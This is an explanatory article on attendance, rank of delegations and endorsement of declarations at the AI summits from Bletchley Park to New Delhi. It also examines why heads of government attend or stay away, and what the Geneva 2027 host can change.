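# Who attends international AI safety summits, and what the absence of leaders, the United States or China means for their legitimacy

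## What are the AI summits, and how can a government take part?

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. The first took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Ministers, officials, company executives and researchers attend, along with some presidents and prime ministers.

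The presidents of the United States and China have so far sent others to the summits in their place, ranging in rank from vice president to vice minister. Whether this weakens the summits depends on what a leader withholds by staying away. That is easy to misjudge, because the series has very little formal structure and a government can take part without participating fully.

### From "Safety" to "Impact"

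Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first summit on 7 June 2023, during a trip to Washington for talks with President Biden. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cited a warning by dozens of experts a week earlier that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. It also presented Britain as a suitable host because the country ranked third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, and was freer to move quickly since leaving the European Union.

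Sunak was concerned about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained why to members of parliament a week after it ended, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected the models of 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times that investment. Higher spending had reliably produced more capable models, but nobody, including the developers, could predict what a new model would be able to do, and by default almost anyone would be able to use it.

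Two dangers followed from this, and the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) put both at the centre of the agenda. One was misuse, for example by someone planning a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over systems that do not act as their makers intended. The organisers left misinformation, bias and mass automation mainly to existing international bodies and national governments. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that advised the organisers, writes in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023) that delegates disagreed about this division. Some wanted more attention to harms that people could already observe, and others to whether poorer countries would share in the benefits.

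Later hosts moved much further from the original brief. The 2023 meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, but France called its own the AI Action Summit. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, President Macron wanted to project optimism and attract investment. He also made the summit much larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had planned for about 100 participants. India then held the AI Impact Summit, with panels on using AI in finance, healthcare and farming. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that the summit's declaration left out frontier AI altogether. The Swiss have chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for their summit.

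A government that sent a senior figure to Bletchley Park and a junior one to New Delhi had not necessarily become less interested in the summits, because the two hosts had invited it to rather different meetings.

### A series without a treaty

International summits usually grow out of an organisation. States sign a treaty, the treaty creates a secretariat (a permanent office with its own staff), and the secretariat convenes the meetings, as with the yearly UN climate conferences. The AI summits began without an organisation, as *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) observes, drawing on a workshop with people who had organised the earlier summits. In practice the host decides whom to invite, sets the agenda and finds the staff, and there is no fixed procedure for choosing the next host. A July 2026 update with the same title (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues,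 2026) still found informal governance and an ad hoc secretariat, although countries had by then come forward as hosts through 2028.

Because the host controls the guest list, a country may be absent simply because it wasn't invited. Britain wanted a small meeting at Bletchley Park, so it brought together 28 countries, including itself, and the European Union, leaving out most of the world. By contrast, the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is open to all 193 member states (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

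The texts agreed at the summits are not binding. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve". They promise to build policies on AI risk and to collaborate "as appropriate", while accepting that their approaches may differ with national circumstances. The declaration contains no deadline for those policies, no penalty and nothing for a parliament to ratify. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants argued that voluntary commitments would in time need a legal footing. More than two years later, the initiatives from New Delhi were still "voluntary and non-binding", according to Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*.

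Endorsing such a text creates no legal duty, so a government that refuses is objecting to its wording, to the others endorsing it, or to the idea of a common text.

### What a government decides

An invited government has to decide whether to attend, whom to send, whether that person will speak, whether to endorse the summit's text and, afterwards, whether to act on it. Governments often take part in some of these ways and not others, though news coverage tends to treat the choices as a single decision.

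The Paris summit shows most plainly that sending a senior delegate does not mean a government will endorse the declaration. The United States sent its vice president, JD Vance, who gave a prominent speech against heavy regulation, and then declined to endorse the text. Britain, which had founded the series, also declined, but for nearly the opposite reason. A spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. China endorsed the declaration.

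A government can endorse a summit's declaration without attending. New Zealand was not at the Bletchley Park summit but joined its declaration in October 2024, almost a year later.

A single summit can also produce several texts, each backed by a different group. At Bletchley Park, all the governments present agreed the declaration on the first day. On the second day, their ministers agreed to support a scientific report on AI risks, and a smaller group of governments met separately with company executives and agreed a plan for testing new models before release. China joined the first two agreements but not the third. Reporters interpreted this as a Chinese refusal, but Clifford told the committee that there had been no disagreement. He said the organisers had always meant to reserve that session for "like-minded" countries with a history of security cooperation, partly because Chinese and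 Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets.

Cuéllar, whose organisation had a seat in the closed session, wrote that China had signed the testing commitment. The UK government's summary fits Clifford's conflicting account, because it attributes the testing plan only to "a number of countries" and the companies. A claim that a country "signed at Bletchley" is therefore unclear unless it names the text.

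Governments' actions after a summit are harder to see than what they sign. Some action followed from Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a public body for testing models, and the scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared a week before the Paris summit. AI companies promised at Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but IAPS found after the New Delhi summit that several had still not done so. A government can also act without endorsing a summit's text. Britain kept its institute after refusing to sign the Paris text, though within days it changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security".

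### Ranks and envoys

The level of representation is the rank of the most senior person a government sends. The highest-ranking people are the head of state, who represents the country, and the head of government, who runs its administration. In the United States the president is both. In Britain the king is head of state and the prime minister governs. India has a largely ceremonial president and a powerful prime minister. China's president is head of state and its premier is head of government, but Xi Jinping, who is both president and leader of the Communist Party, makes the final decisions. When people say that a country's "leader" stayed away, they mean the person who holds the real power, whatever their title.

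| Rank | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | President | President |
| Head of government | President | Premier |
| Deputy to a leader | Vice president | Vice president, vice premiers |
| Minister | Secretary of a department | Minister |
| Vice minister | Deputy secretary or under secretary | Vice minister |
| Official | Adviser, ambassador | Department head, ambassador |

Rank is only a rough guide. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He doesn't run a ministry, but he works for the president. His Chinese counterpart there, Chen Jiachang, was a vice minister of science and technology. The two men's ranks are hard to compare, and Kratsios's closeness to the president may matter more than his title. Rank also doesn't reflect how large a delegation is or how much it does. IAPS noted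 that China brought fewer people to New Delhi than to Paris and made fewer announcements.

A special envoy is someone a leader sends to speak on his or her behalf. The title does not imply a fixed rank, so a vice premier, a minister or a retired politician may hold it. By naming an envoy, a leader who stays home can still lend personal authority to what the delegation says. A vice minister without the title also speaks for the government, but usually has less authority to settle matters outside the ministry's responsibilities.

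Unlike the G20, a forum of large economies, the AI summits have no clear expectations about whether leaders attend or who makes up a delegation. Velasco and colleagues warn that the resulting mix of presidents and lower officials can cause tension and make governments look unevenly committed. But without an agreed standard, it is difficult to say that a country has sent someone too junior, so observers compare its delegation with its previous one or with its rival's.

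### Who writes the text

Officials, rather than leaders, draft most summit declarations. The main drafters are sherpas, the personal representatives who prepare a summit for a head of state or government. The host's team usually consults the other governments, circulates a draft, collects objections, and trims or softens the disputed passages until enough governments will accept the text. By the time leaders arrive, they mainly have to approve it.

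The Bletchley Park summit followed this pattern. Clifford's fellow representative was Jonathan Black, who had earlier been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and G20, as Public Sector Executive reported. The two began formal discussions with other countries in early September 2023, about eight weeks before the summit, and Clifford said he had also done a lot of work with the Chinese government during the preparations. The definition of frontier AI was contentious at first, but the negotiators agreed on one. To reach agreement, they accepted a text that Clifford himself called "relatively high-level". They did not settle what to do about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

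Britain published the declaration on 1 November, the day for ministers, before the leaders' session on 2 November. Agreeing the text therefore did not require a president or prime minister to attend. China sent neither, but had taken part in the talks that produced the declaration.

This suggests that an absent leader can still influence the wording, though leaders' attendance still matters. Velasco and colleagues argue that when the host's own leader is visibly invested in a summit, negotiators can use that attention to win commitments that officials would not get alone. They also distinguish levels of involvement, from watching, through joining the discussion, to negotiating the final document. By this measure, a president at a meeting of a hundred delegations may be much less involved than a vice minister's staff who have spent weeks on the draft.

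The United States and China matter far more than the other invited governments. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 and China had 15%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and institutions in the two countries produced 94 of that year's 107 notable AI models. If neither government intended to follow a text on frontier AI, most of the developers it concerned would be working in countries that did not plan to apply it.

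## Who attended each summit, at what rank, and who signed?

The United States and China sent delegations to all four summits. Both governments endorsed the main text at every summit except Seoul, where China did not, and Paris, where the United States did not.

| Summit | Countries taking part | Heads of state or government | Head of US delegation | Head of Chinese delegation | US endorsed? | China endorsed? |
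|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | 2 in person, up to 3 by video | Kamala Harris, vice president | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 20 | 5 to 8, by video | Kamala Harris, vice president, by video | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 100 | Several dozen | JD Vance, vice president | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | No | Yes |
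| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 100 | About 20 | Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | Yes | Yes |

Sources disagree about several of these entries, often because some count people who joined by video and others don't, or because some count the governments that endorsed a text rather than those that attended. The Seoul summit produced one text for leaders and another for ministers. The table uses the ministers' text because China was not part of the leaders' session.

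### Two levels of meeting at Bletchley Park

Sunak, the host, and Giorgia Meloni of Italy are the only heads of government in the official group photograph from Bletchley Park. The caption in *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023), an AFP report in The Jordan Times, identifies the other six people as Vice President Harris, the president of the European Commission, the UN secretary-general, Australia's deputy prime minister, and the economy ministers of France and Germany.

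South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave a much higher figure. Its *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023) counts "ten heads of state" at the leaders' meeting on 2 November but names only six people. Three of them (Harris, the UN secretary-general and the Commission president) led no country. Sunak and Kishida Fumio of Japan were heads of government. The only head of state was South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, who took part by video. Japan and Singapore were also due to join by video, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023). In total, two national leaders attended in person and at most three by video.

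The senior American on the first day was Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who took the stage alongside Wu Zhaohui, according to Newsweek's *China Joins West To Talk AI Rules Amid Tech Rivalry*. On the second day it was Harris, who joined the smaller meeting. Wu led the Chinese delegation throughout and spoke at the opening plenary, according to CGTN (2023), a Chinese state broadcaster.

It is less clear whether Wu took part on the second day. AFP reported that China was not invited to that day's more sensitive discussions, but the Chinese science ministry then said that Wu had been there, according to a Reuters report that Kontan published as *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. Both accounts can be right. According to the South Korean record, a ministerial meeting ran over both days, while the leaders' meeting took place only on the second. Wu could have attended the ministerial meeting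 on both days without joining Sunak's meeting with the leaders.

Reuters suggested that he might have stayed out of the public events because of protocol, as he was junior to the others in the leaders' meeting. The rest of the evidence suggests that his country mattered more than his rank, and that a Chinese vice premier would probably have stayed out of that meeting too. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said the day before that China might not belong in sessions for "like-minded countries", and Clifford gave parliament a similar explanation a week later.

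The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, although it has no signatures in the usual sense. The text published by the UK government ends with a list headed "The countries represented were", so attending the summit and endorsing the declaration were almost the same thing. The membership was still changing just before the summit. UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees updated the day before the opening, omits Chile, which appears in the declaration, and includes New Zealand, which joined the declaration only later.

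The second day's text, on testing AI models, had a far shorter list. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies. The list includes the United States but not China, contrary to Cuéllar's account.

### What China joined at Seoul

The two hosts of the second summit held a leaders' meeting online on 21 May 2024 and a ministers' meeting in person in Seoul the next day. Most of the confusion about China's participation comes from treating these as one meeting.

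The leaders' session lasted an hour and 42 minutes, based on the timings in *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Nine countries took part, along with the European Union, the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and some AI developers. Harris again represented the United States (The Washington Times, 2024). Yoon and Sunak chaired the session, Justin Trudeau of Canada took part, and Kishida delivered a video message. Lawrence Wong of Singapore planned to join (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit*, 2024). That makes five leaders, or eight if the leaders of France, Germany and Italy also took part. Joining online takes much less effort than flying to Seoul, so these figures are not really comparable with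 those for Paris or New Delhi.

The session produced the Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the European Union endorsed. Australia, the tenth country, endorsed it without joining the session. The same ten countries had backed the testing text at Bletchley Park. China was again outside the group, but it had not refused anything. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the organisers followed the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

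China attended that meeting. Its government is on the participant lists in *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the UK Government, which co-hosted the summit, and *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The British list has 20 governments and the Japanese one 19, because the British list covers the whole summit and so includes Italy, which had been in the online session. Neither list names delegates, so they don't show who led the Chinese delegation. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Tencent and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, also attended.

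Sources also conflict on whether China endorsed the ministers' text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that Chinese representatives signed it, but the published lists of signatories do not include China. UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the press release that closed the summit, lists 27 countries and the European Union, and the Japanese ministry gives the same 27. A separate paragraph in the British release credits China with taking part "in-person" and engaging in the discussions, but not with endorsing anything. The Independent also reported that China joined the talks but did not sign.

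The two governments' lists match country by country, which makes them much better evidence than one sentence in a commentary. The commentary's mistake may stem from the separate safety commitments that 16 companies, including at least one Chinese firm, signed the day before.

The statement went further than the Bletchley text. Governments agreed to develop shared thresholds for "severe risks", the points at which a model's abilities become too dangerous without safeguards. Their examples included models that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon and models that could evade human oversight.

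Of the 20 governments that took part in the summit, all but China endorsed the statement. Eight others endorsed it without appearing on the list of participants: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. This brought the total to 27, so the number of endorsements is a poor guide to the number of delegations.

### The totals for Paris and New Delhi

CSIS counted several dozen heads of state or government at the Paris summit. Zhang Guoqing, a Chinese vice premier, attended as Xi's special envoy. Sources, including DW (2025), agree that China endorsed the final statement and that the United States and Britain did not.

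Published totals range from 58 to 64, mostly because they differ in what they count and the date of the count.

On the day, 58 countries endorsed the text, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) and BOOM's *India, France Lead AI Summit as US, UK Refuse to Sign Declaration*. BOOM adds that more might join later. *Paris Summit* also lists the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. Adding them gives 60, which matches the "60 signatories so far" in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*.

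Later counts differ. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributes its number to the French president's office. CSIS also gives 61, but counts "countries and regional blocs" together, which would mean about 59 countries. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 including the two organisations, or about 62 countries. The safest statement is that 58 countries endorsed the text on 11 February 2025 and between one and four more followed.

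The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) refers to participants from over 100 countries in Paris. These included companies, researchers and civil society groups as well as government leaders, so some countries may have had no official delegation. Subtracting the 58 signatories from that total therefore does not show how many governments refused to sign. The United States and Britain refused publicly, but other countries may be missing from the list only because nobody from their governments was there to be asked.

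Eighty-six countries and two organisations initially endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A later count gives 89, which means one more government had joined if the figure includes the organisations, or three more if it covers only countries. Either way, the total was well above the one for Paris, and this time it included both the United States and China.

The US and Chinese delegations, led by Kratsios and Chen, were more junior than in Paris. Before the summit, India announced about 20 visiting leaders, but its list included some vice presidents, as did South Korea's count for Bletchley Park.

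### Comparing rank with endorsement

If a delegation's rank showed how committed its government was to the summit, senior delegations should endorse texts more often than junior ones. A rough way to check is to score delegations by rank, with 5 points for a head of state or government, 4 for a deputy to a leader, 3 for a minister, 2 for a vice minister and 1 for any other official.

Kratsios does not fit neatly on this scale. His score of 2 is a compromise, and a 1 or 3 would not change the result below.

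The United States and China sent more senior representatives to Paris than to New Delhi a year later, but one of the two governments refused to endorse the Paris text, while both endorsed the New Delhi text. Vance and Zhang, who went to Paris, both score 4 for rank, compared with 2 for Kratsios and Chen, who went to New Delhi.

When the other summits are included, senior and junior delegations have the same rate of endorsement, 75%. Four of the eight delegations were senior, with a score of 4: the American ones at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and the Chinese one in Paris. Three of them endorsed. Three of the four junior delegations also endorsed; these were the Chinese ones at Bletchley Park, Seoul and New Delhi, and the American one in New Delhi. The head of China's Seoul delegation has no exact score but attended a meeting for ministers, so a score above 3 is very unlikely.

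This is weak evidence. If rank made no difference, the two refusals would be equally likely to fall on any of the 28 possible pairs among the eight delegations. In 12 of those pairs, both delegations belong to the same group, either the senior four or the junior four. Chance alone would therefore put both refusals in one group 43% of the time. Since even that result, the most lopsided possible, couldn't have shown that rank matters, the even split doesn't show that it is irrelevant.

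The cases also differ in ways the score does not measure. The American president changed between Seoul and Paris. Under Biden, a vice president took part twice and the United States endorsed both times. Under Trump, the government refused a text after sending a vice president and endorsed one after sending a White House official, probably more because of what the texts contained than who travelled. China had the same leader throughout. It endorsed the Bletchley text with a vice minister present, the Paris text with a vice premier and the New Delhi text with a vice minister again, so doubling and then halving its score made no visible difference. It did not endorse the text that contained risk thresholds.

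At Seoul, Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister to the ministers' meeting, and Germany's representatives included a state secretary, a post just below minister. Both countries endorsed the statement, as did the eight governments that do not appear among the participants. A fair number of cases therefore support the claim that a government can endorse a statement without sending anyone senior. Among the eight delegations discussed here, only Vance's visit to Paris supports the claim that a government may send someone very senior and still refuse to endorse.

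## Why do heads of government attend or stay away, and what can a host change?

A government can endorse a summit's text without sending its leader, so a president or prime minister who attends must want something a deputy could not get. Leaders often go to meet a counterpart, gain publicity at home or do the host a favour, and seldom to influence the wording, which officials have usually settled in advance.

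### What a leader's time is worth

Diplomacy already takes up much of a leader's time, so attending a new summit means giving up something else. Recent American presidents spent about a third of their days in office visiting or hosting foreign leaders, according to *State Visits and Leader Survival* (2020), a summary by the political scientists Malis and Smith of their own research.

This is why people read meaning into a leader's attendance. Political scientists call an action a costly signal if it demands so much that someone who didn't mean it would probably not take it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to send one. They can sink costs, which means bearing them up front, for example by mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders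 never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. He acknowledged that real crises do not always follow this logic.

Fearon distinguished sinking costs from tying hands when writing about threats between states, and Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, used the distinction to ask how institutions influence what states do. A leader who flies to an AI summit spends perhaps two days, which is a sunk cost. Endorsing a text on camera could also tie the leader's hands, but the AI summits' texts are so vague that voters would struggle to spot a breach. A leader's presence therefore shows that he or she thought the meeting worth two days, but it is weak evidence of what the government will do next. Two days is also a modest sunk cost, and Quek's experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* found that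 sunk costs can make a signal more credible when they are high.

Malis and Smith's model of state visits helps to explain why so many leaders send a deputy. In the model, the visitor always gives something up to make the trip, but receives a promised concession only if the other leader stays in office. If the concession is worth four times what the visitor gives up, and nothing else matters, the visit is worthwhile when the other leader has a better than one in four chance of staying in office.

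The main uncertainty about a summit is whether it will produce anything. Suppose the hoped-for result is again worth four times the cost of the leader's trip and has a 50% chance of happening. The expected benefit is then twice the cost, which would justify the trip if the alternative were sending no one. But if a deputy would secure nine-tenths of that benefit, the leader's own presence adds only a fifth of what the trip costs. These numbers are invented, but a leader's staff have to compare going with sending a deputy.

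Leaders usually decide to attend for benefits they can get only by going themselves. A prime minister can meet several counterparts without making separate trips, and can look influential abroad to people at home. Attending is also a favour to the host, who may later return it.

The risk of failure discourages leaders from attending, because a summit that collapses embarrasses a leader more than a deputy. A government may also send someone junior deliberately. During the Egyptian protests of 2011, the Obama administration sent President Mubarak a former ambassador who had been out of government for over a decade. *State Visits and Leader Survival* (2019), an earlier draft of Malis and Smith's study, explains the choice as a way to talk to Mubarak without appearing to support a government that was about to fall.

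### What studies of leaders' travel have found

The best estimates of how much a visit helps a leader stay in office come from Malis and Smith (2020), who studied US presidents' meetings with foreign leaders, in the United States and abroad, from 1960 to 2013. Their data contain 6,023 yearly records on 1,156 leaders. Leaders who had such a meeting had a 51% to 70% lower risk of losing office, depending on the type of visit and the statistical model. Malis and Smith suggest that rivals at home see the visit as a sign that the US government, with its huge intelligence services, expects the leader to last.

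Part of that gap must come from whom presidents choose to meet. They favoured leaders who bought more American goods and voted with the United States at the United Nations, and they avoided those who were old, facing street protests or approaching an election. Malis and Smith adjusted for these factors, but not for what presidents privately knew about a leader's prospects. They theorise that visits reveal this knowledge. The 51% to 70% is therefore not the effect of the meeting alone.

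Leaders also seem to return the favour. In the year after a meeting, their countries voted slightly more in line with the United States at the UN. Their imports from the United States were about 6% higher than otherwise expected if the president had travelled to them, and 3% higher if the leader had gone to the United States.

No American president has attended an AI summit, so no leader has been able to meet one there. The president's absence may also keep other leaders away, since those who would have come for a half-hour meeting with the president have one less reason to attend.

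Habit also affects where leaders travel. *The Diplomatic Core* (Lebovic and Saunders, 2016) studied trips by American presidents and secretaries of state from 1946 to 2010. Most trips followed fairly stable national interests and diplomatic routine, with only limited evidence that crises changed the pattern. Presidents also tended to follow their secretaries of state to a country more than secretaries followed presidents. This suggests that a minister's attendance at a new summit can prepare the way for a leader's. But the AI summits change their host and name each time and have no fixed date, which makes it hard for them to become routine.

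Lee and Kim (2024), in *Travel to allies or adversaries?*, give crises a larger role. They treated American officials' visits between 1950 and 2010 as shares of a limited total, so more time in one country meant less in another. Officials spent more time with allies during those allies' security crises, whereas visits to adversaries had more to do with politics at home. This method may explain why their result differs, since most earlier studies treated each visit as independent of the others.

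All of this evidence is American, and most of it concerns bilateral visits, so it is a rough guide to whether, for example, a Canadian prime minister will attend a two-day summit with dozens of delegations.

### The missing G7 leaders at Bletchley Park

Only two leaders from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, attended the Bletchley Park summit in person. They were Rishi Sunak of Britain, the host, and Giorgia Meloni of Italy. Joe Biden of the United States, Justin Trudeau of Canada, Emmanuel Macron of France and Olaf Scholz of Germany stayed away, and Kishida Fumio of Japan was due to join only by video.

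Eleven days before the summit opened, Bloomberg's *Sunak's AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported from anonymous sources that Scholz and Trudeau would join Biden in skipping it, while Macron and Kishida had not decided. Canada planned to send its industry minister and Germany its digital minister, and every invited country was sending someone senior. The Independent reported that Downing Street had to deny that world leaders were snubbing the summit.

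Bloomberg's sources gave no reason for Scholz's or Trudeau's absence. The only clear explanation was for a leader from outside the G7. Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel had been due to attend until the war in Gaza began, less than four weeks before the summit. The war also made it uncertain whether Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, would attend, but she did. The British government said only that "International representation will vary by country" and that the right people would be there.

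Any explanation of the other absences is therefore guesswork. The war may have kept other leaders busy too, but the summit also gave them little to do. Officials aimed to finish the declaration by 25 October, a week before anyone arrived. Britain had also scaled back ideas such as a new regulatory body because other countries seemed unenthusiastic, according to Africanews (2023).

Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the summit was "about Sunak appearing as a world leader", and concluded that it mattered who turned up. Sunak's aim also helps to explain why other leaders stayed away, since a visiting leader would have spent a day improving a rival politician's standing, in a country that Menon thought too small a market to set global rules alone. Meloni may have had more to gain than most, since Italy was about to take over the G7 presidency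 for 2024.

The thin list of names did not stop governments from agreeing the declaration. The cost to Sunak was mainly in publicity.

### Why leaders went to New Delhi

*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, 2026) reports that at least 20 heads of state and government attended the New Delhi summit, including Macron, who had missed Bletchley Park, and President Lula of Brazil.

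The largest investment pledges were for India, so they do not explain why foreign leaders such as the president of Brazil attended. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged a combined $210 billion for AI and data infrastructure in the country. OpenAI announced a partnership with the Tata Group, and Anthropic announced one with Infosys. Prime Minister Modi could present these deals as a success.

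Visitors also had other business to do. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were there, and a leader who wanted a data centre or a research laboratory could approach them directly. The American delegation announced World Bank funding to help countries buy AI systems and a programme to connect foreign AI companies with American ones. A minister could have pursued most of this, though executives probably make more time for a president.

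The subject also suited more governments. India promoted the event as the first high-level AI gathering in the Global South, and the event's focus on using AI was relevant to countries that don't build frontier models. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told Jett and Perlo that India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea of AI as a race between the United States and China. Appearing beside Modi was useful at home for leaders who dislike choosing between the two countries.

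Another reason to attend was Modi himself, who governs about a sixth of the world's people. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, met him during the summit and secured Geneva as the next venue, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The meeting probably did more to confirm the choice than to decide it, because the Swiss government had announced a month earlier that it had the money and preparations in place, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

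None of these leaders had to explain publicly why they came, so it is hard to say how much each reason mattered. Although more leaders came to New Delhi, attendees told Jett and Perlo that the summit was open to far more people than earlier ones but had fewer of the senior government and business figures who make policy.

### What a host can change

A host can change what a leader gives up to attend and gains from it, but it cannot prevent a war or make its country more important.

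The easiest improvement a host can make is to announce the summit earlier. Sunak announced the Bletchley Park summit less than five months before it opened, when many leaders already had plans for the autumn. With more notice, leaders can reserve the date before other commitments fill their diaries, and their staff have time to arrange other meetings around it. The drawback is that the host must choose a theme long before anyone knows which AI problems will be urgent. A host can also choose a bad date, as happened with New Delhi's summit, which clashed with the Lunar New Year, China's biggest holiday.

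A longer guest list gives leaders more peers to meet but makes discussion harder. Britain's summit, with 28 countries and roughly 100 people, was small enough for a real discussion, but Meloni had only one other head of government to meet in person. A leader in New Delhi had about 20. Each leader who accepts therefore gives others more reason to attend.

This makes early acceptances valuable, and a host that has some should publicise them. Britain declined to confirm names in advance, so the coverage was about who wasn't coming. But once a host publishes a list, any withdrawal becomes a story too. A big meeting also takes up leaders' time and attention. If 20 of them speak for ten minutes each, the speeches alone last more than three hours. New Delhi, where over 250,000 people registered, also had long queues, visa problems and blocked roads.

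Hosts can save leaders time by scheduling their meeting separately from the experts' sessions. Britain held the leaders' meeting at Bletchley Park on the second day, so Vice President Harris needed to attend for only one day. But by the time leaders arrived, Britain had already published the declaration, which left them little to settle.

The Seoul summit took this much further by holding its leaders' session online, so leaders did not have to travel. But they could not meet privately on the sidelines, and joining online takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence of commitment. When governments met in person the next day, most sent ministers, according to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*.

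Promising a result is harder to get right. If officials finish the text early, leaders run little risk of a public failure but have less reason to come. A host could give them a reason by leaving one or two decisions open, but the leaders might then publicly fail to agree, or the host might weaken the text to secure agreement. An ambitious promise, such as a proposal for binding rules, also attracts governments that want it and gives the others a reason to stay away.

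Investment announcements avoid this problem, since a company can build a data centre without any agreement between leaders. That probably explains much of their appeal to recent hosts, though critics complain that they turn a summit into a trade fair.

Finally, a host can bring in a co-host. Britain and South Korea ran the Seoul summit together, and Modi co-chaired the Paris summit with Macron, who then travelled to Modi's summit a year later. A co-host brings at least one more leader with a personal stake in success. But the co-host also wants a say over the agenda and a share of the credit, which is a sacrifice for a host that organised the summit partly to look important.

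### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland has given governments ample notice of its summit. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, announced the dates on 6 July 2026, 350 days before the opening. He was speaking at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, to an audience from more than 170 countries, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports. The organisers have set two broad priorities: prosperity from AI for everyone, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes this framework as deliberately open to new developments.

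The Swiss president will be less of a draw than Modi was. Switzerland's seven-member Federal Council governs collectively, and its presidency passes to a different member each year, so Parmelin will no longer be president when the summit takes place. To compensate, the council in August 2026 appointed Fabiola Gianotti as the summit's delegate. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, from 2016 to 2025 and was the first person to serve two full terms as its head.

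Her duties include recruiting senior guests from Switzerland and abroad, shaping the summit's scientific and political direction, and encouraging initiatives that could come out of it. Her experience should help her attract researchers and the many governments that fund CERN. It is less clear that an invitation from a physicist will persuade a president to attend, although the foreign ministry is also involved.

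Switzerland is also separating the expert meetings from the main event, but by months instead of a day. The earlier meetings, called Road to Geneva, are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Leaders could spend the two days in June deciding between proposals if these meetings work them out in advance, but will have as little to do as they had at Bletchley Park if the meetings only produce reports.

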